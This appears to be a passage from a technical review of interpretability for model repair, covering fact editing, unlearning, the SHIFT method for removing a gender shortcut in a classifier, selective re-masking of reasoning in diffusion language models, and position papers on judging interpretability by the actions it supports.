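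The difference appeared when Guo and colleagues asked about the athletes in a multiple-choice format that the edits had not used. Edits to the lookup layers beat the other methods by more than 40% in how often the model chose the new sport. The researchers also retrained the edited models on the true sports of half the athletes and tested them on the other half. As much as 63% of the supposedly forgotten information returned after edits guided by causal tracing, and about 20% after edits to the lookup layers. Knowing one athlete's sport helps little in guessing another's, so the edits had probably not removed most of the information that returned.

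These gains did not appear in every test. When the researchers edited a model to link every player of one sport to golf instead, most methods did about equally well. Guo and colleagues also agree with Hase and colleagues about the older methods, since edits guided by causal tracing or attribution patching were often no better than updating the whole model. The two results can both be right, because Guo and colleagues compared ways of choosing a region and did not test whether a higher score for a particular fact predicts a better edit of that fact.

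Later studies give no simple rule for choosing where to edit. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) examined Dream and LLaDA, two models that fill in masked positions in a text instead of writing from left to right. In both models, gradient-based attribution and switching off MLPs largely agreed with causal tracing about which layers mattered, with rank correlations of at least 0.90. In LLaDA, the layers with high tracing effects were also the best to edit (correlation 0.98). In Dream, the correlation was only 0.33, because edits kept working in later layers where the tracing effects had fallen. Agreement between several methods on a location therefore doesn't show that it is the best place to edit.

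The location of a single fact can also depend on how the prompt is worded. In *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026), causal tracing placed the Eiffel Tower's connection with Paris at layer 12, 16 or 20, depending on which of three wordings was used, so an engineer choosing one layer to edit could justify any of them.

Some editing methods still choose layers by causal tracing, as *Moir* (2026) does. In *Towards Localized and Disentangled Knowledge Editing for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), traced layers did better than the last three layers on four of five measures, although the margin was under half a point on three of these. The last layers are a weak comparison, however. Hase and colleagues had found that a well-chosen fixed layer made the tracing results unnecessary.

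*LACUNA* (2026) points out that researchers normally don't know which weights hold the knowledge they want a model to unlearn. Treating the top-scoring weights as the true location is circular, because it tests only whether two attribution methods agree. *LACUNA* therefore sets the storage location before training the model on the data, so researchers can check an unlearning method against a known location.

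Knowing where a model stores a fact may not be enough to remove it without damaging other knowledge. *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* (2026) held the data and the unlearning algorithms fixed and varied only the model. All three algorithms removed knowledge with less damage to the rest when the model was more disentangled, meaning that its representations of different things overlapped less. Finding the weights that store a dangerous fact doesn't separate it from useful facts that share those weights.

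### A repair in which a person chose what to remove

Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) did use attribution to make a successful repair in *Sparse Feature Circuits*. They trained a classifier on the internal activations of Pythia-70M, a very small language model, to tell professors from nurses by their biographies. In the training data every professor was a man and every nurse was a woman, so gender predicted the label perfectly.

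Their method, called SHIFT, first divides the model's activations into features with sparse autoencoders. It then estimates how much setting each feature to zero would change the classifier's output. Plain attribution patching underestimated some effects in the earliest layers, so the researchers used a version of IG that takes the gradient at ten points between the feature's value and zero. A person then examined the high-scoring features, judged which had nothing to do with the profession, and set those to zero. In an optional last step, the researchers retrained the classifier on the remaining features.

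They tested the result on balanced data, which included female professors and male nurses. The gender column shows how often the classifier's answer matched the person's gender, where 50% means no relationship.

| Classifier | Profession | Gender | Worst of the four groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| SHIFT | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| SHIFT with retraining | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
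| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

The original classifier mostly detected gender. SHIFT with retraining raised its accuracy to that of a classifier trained on balanced data, without using any balanced data.

The scores reduced a very large set of features to a list that a person could read, but they could not identify the faulty ones. Features for nursing and for female pronouns can both have a large effect on the output, and both are excellent predictors in the training data. The person judged that gender is irrelevant to the task. Someone drawing a mask for an attribution penalty needs similar knowledge.

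SHIFT also had an advantage over causal tracing because its score estimated the effect of setting a feature to zero, and the repair also set features to zero. Causal tracing measures the effect of restoring an activation, while ROME rewrites weights.

A person could easily recognise gender as the fault, and the task involved only two professions. The autoencoders also failed to reproduce 1 to 15% of the variation in the activations, and a shortcut in that remainder would not appear as a readable feature. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) tested a different way of choosing features on the same profession task. The new method's accuracy was comparable to SHIFT's or slightly better, and it needed fewer features and much less computing time.

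### Reopening only the words that matter

Liao and Li (2026), in *The Answer Is Not the State*, tested another repair in which the score and the action nearly match. In their setup, a diffusion language model receives new evidence after it has written part of its reasoning and its answer, so the old answer may now be wrong. The repair erases some of the text and lets the model fill the gaps again.

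Erasing only the answer often fails, because the model reads its old reasoning and reaches the same conclusion. In tests of Dream and LLaDA on 50 development questions, accuracy was 46% when the researchers erased only the answer and 99% when they erased the reasoning too. But erasing everything can also remove useful reasoning. On arithmetic problems where the evidence had arrived early, a full reset lowered Dream's accuracy from 64% to 38%. A repair that erased only the harmful words would therefore be useful.

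To find those words, Liao and Li masked the answer, then masked each word or word fragment of the reasoning in turn and measured how much the log-probability of the old answer changed. This leave-one-out score is occlusion applied to the model's own text. They then erased the highest-scoring positions together with the answer and compared the result with erasing the same number of randomly chosen positions.

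Erasing the top-scoring half raised accuracy by 16.8 percentage points more than erasing a random selection did (95% interval 9.0 to 25.2). Erasing the shortest list that held 80% of the total score gave an advantage of 18.2 points. A score in the opposite direction, which measured how much each piece of reasoning depended on the answer, did no better than random selection.

Yet the best partial repair, which erased three quarters of the reasoning, reached only 70% accuracy, less than halfway from 46% to 99%. The reason may be the same as in the smoke alarm example. If two sentences in the reasoning each support the old answer, masking a word in one of them changes little, so both can get low scores and stay in the text. Liao and Li did not test this explanation, but they list interactions between words as a topic for future repair methods.

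Partial repairs also made the model more likely to follow false evidence. When the researchers supplied a planted error, erasing the top half of the reasoning raised the share of answers that followed the error from 30% to 75%. The erased words had made the model less likely to change its old answer, whether the new evidence was good or bad.

### Judging explanations by the actions they support

Results like these have led Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026) to argue, in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, that the field should judge its work by whether it helps people make decisions outside interpretability research. They rate work on concreteness, which is how precisely it specifies an action, and validation, which is how well experiments show that the action is useful. A suggestion that a finding "could inform safety research" rates low on both.

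Orgad and colleagues' checklist covers whether a method generalises to other settings, leaves the model's other abilities intact, and beats prompting and fine-tuning, which need no knowledge of the model's internals. Interpretability methods often fail this last test. Orgad and colleagues cite AxBench, a 2025 benchmark for steering language models, in which prompting and fine-tuning often did better. In 2022, Meng and colleagues compared ROME with fine-tuning, but not with stating the new fact in the prompt.

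Orgad and colleagues also claim that a successful action is evidence that the insight behind it is true of the model. ROME, which they list among the best examples of concrete and validated work, shows the risk of relying on such evidence. Its edits succeed even in layers where the tracing effect is weak, so their success doesn't confirm that tracing found the right layer. A convincing test must also try the same repair at places chosen without the score, as Liao and Li did with random choices.

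In a second position paper, *Explainability Research Must Prioritize Foundations over Ad-hoc Methods*, Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) used a language model to classify 617 explainability papers from three major machine-learning conferences in 2023 and 2024. Of these papers, 77% proposed a new method, while 11% formally defined what an explanation should achieve and 11% included a user study. The classifications are approximate, since they matched the researchers' own in 88% of a sample of 25.

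Moshkovitz and colleagues also surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners who had used explanations in a project. Feature attribution was the most common approach, used by 70.6%. About three quarters said explanations had helped them moderately or significantly, but 44.1% said they did not know how to check an explanation's quality. People who had found explanations useful may have been more likely to respond, and respondents' impressions of being helped are weak evidence when so many did not know how to check the explanations.

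Both papers allow for research that produces no repair. Moshkovitz and colleagues criticize methods that promise to help particular users, but exempt work whose main goal is scientific understanding of how models work. Orgad and colleagues call exploratory work essential and note that the idea of MLPs as key-value stores came before the editing methods that use it.

Causal tracing can be defended in a similar way. Hase and colleagues credit it with showing that the last part of the subject's name is important, and ROME works better there on average than at other positions. Their study repaired nothing and offered no better way to choose a layer, but *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them* (2026) cites its findings as a reason for developing a new method. That method uses the gradients for both the old fact and the new one to choose the layer.
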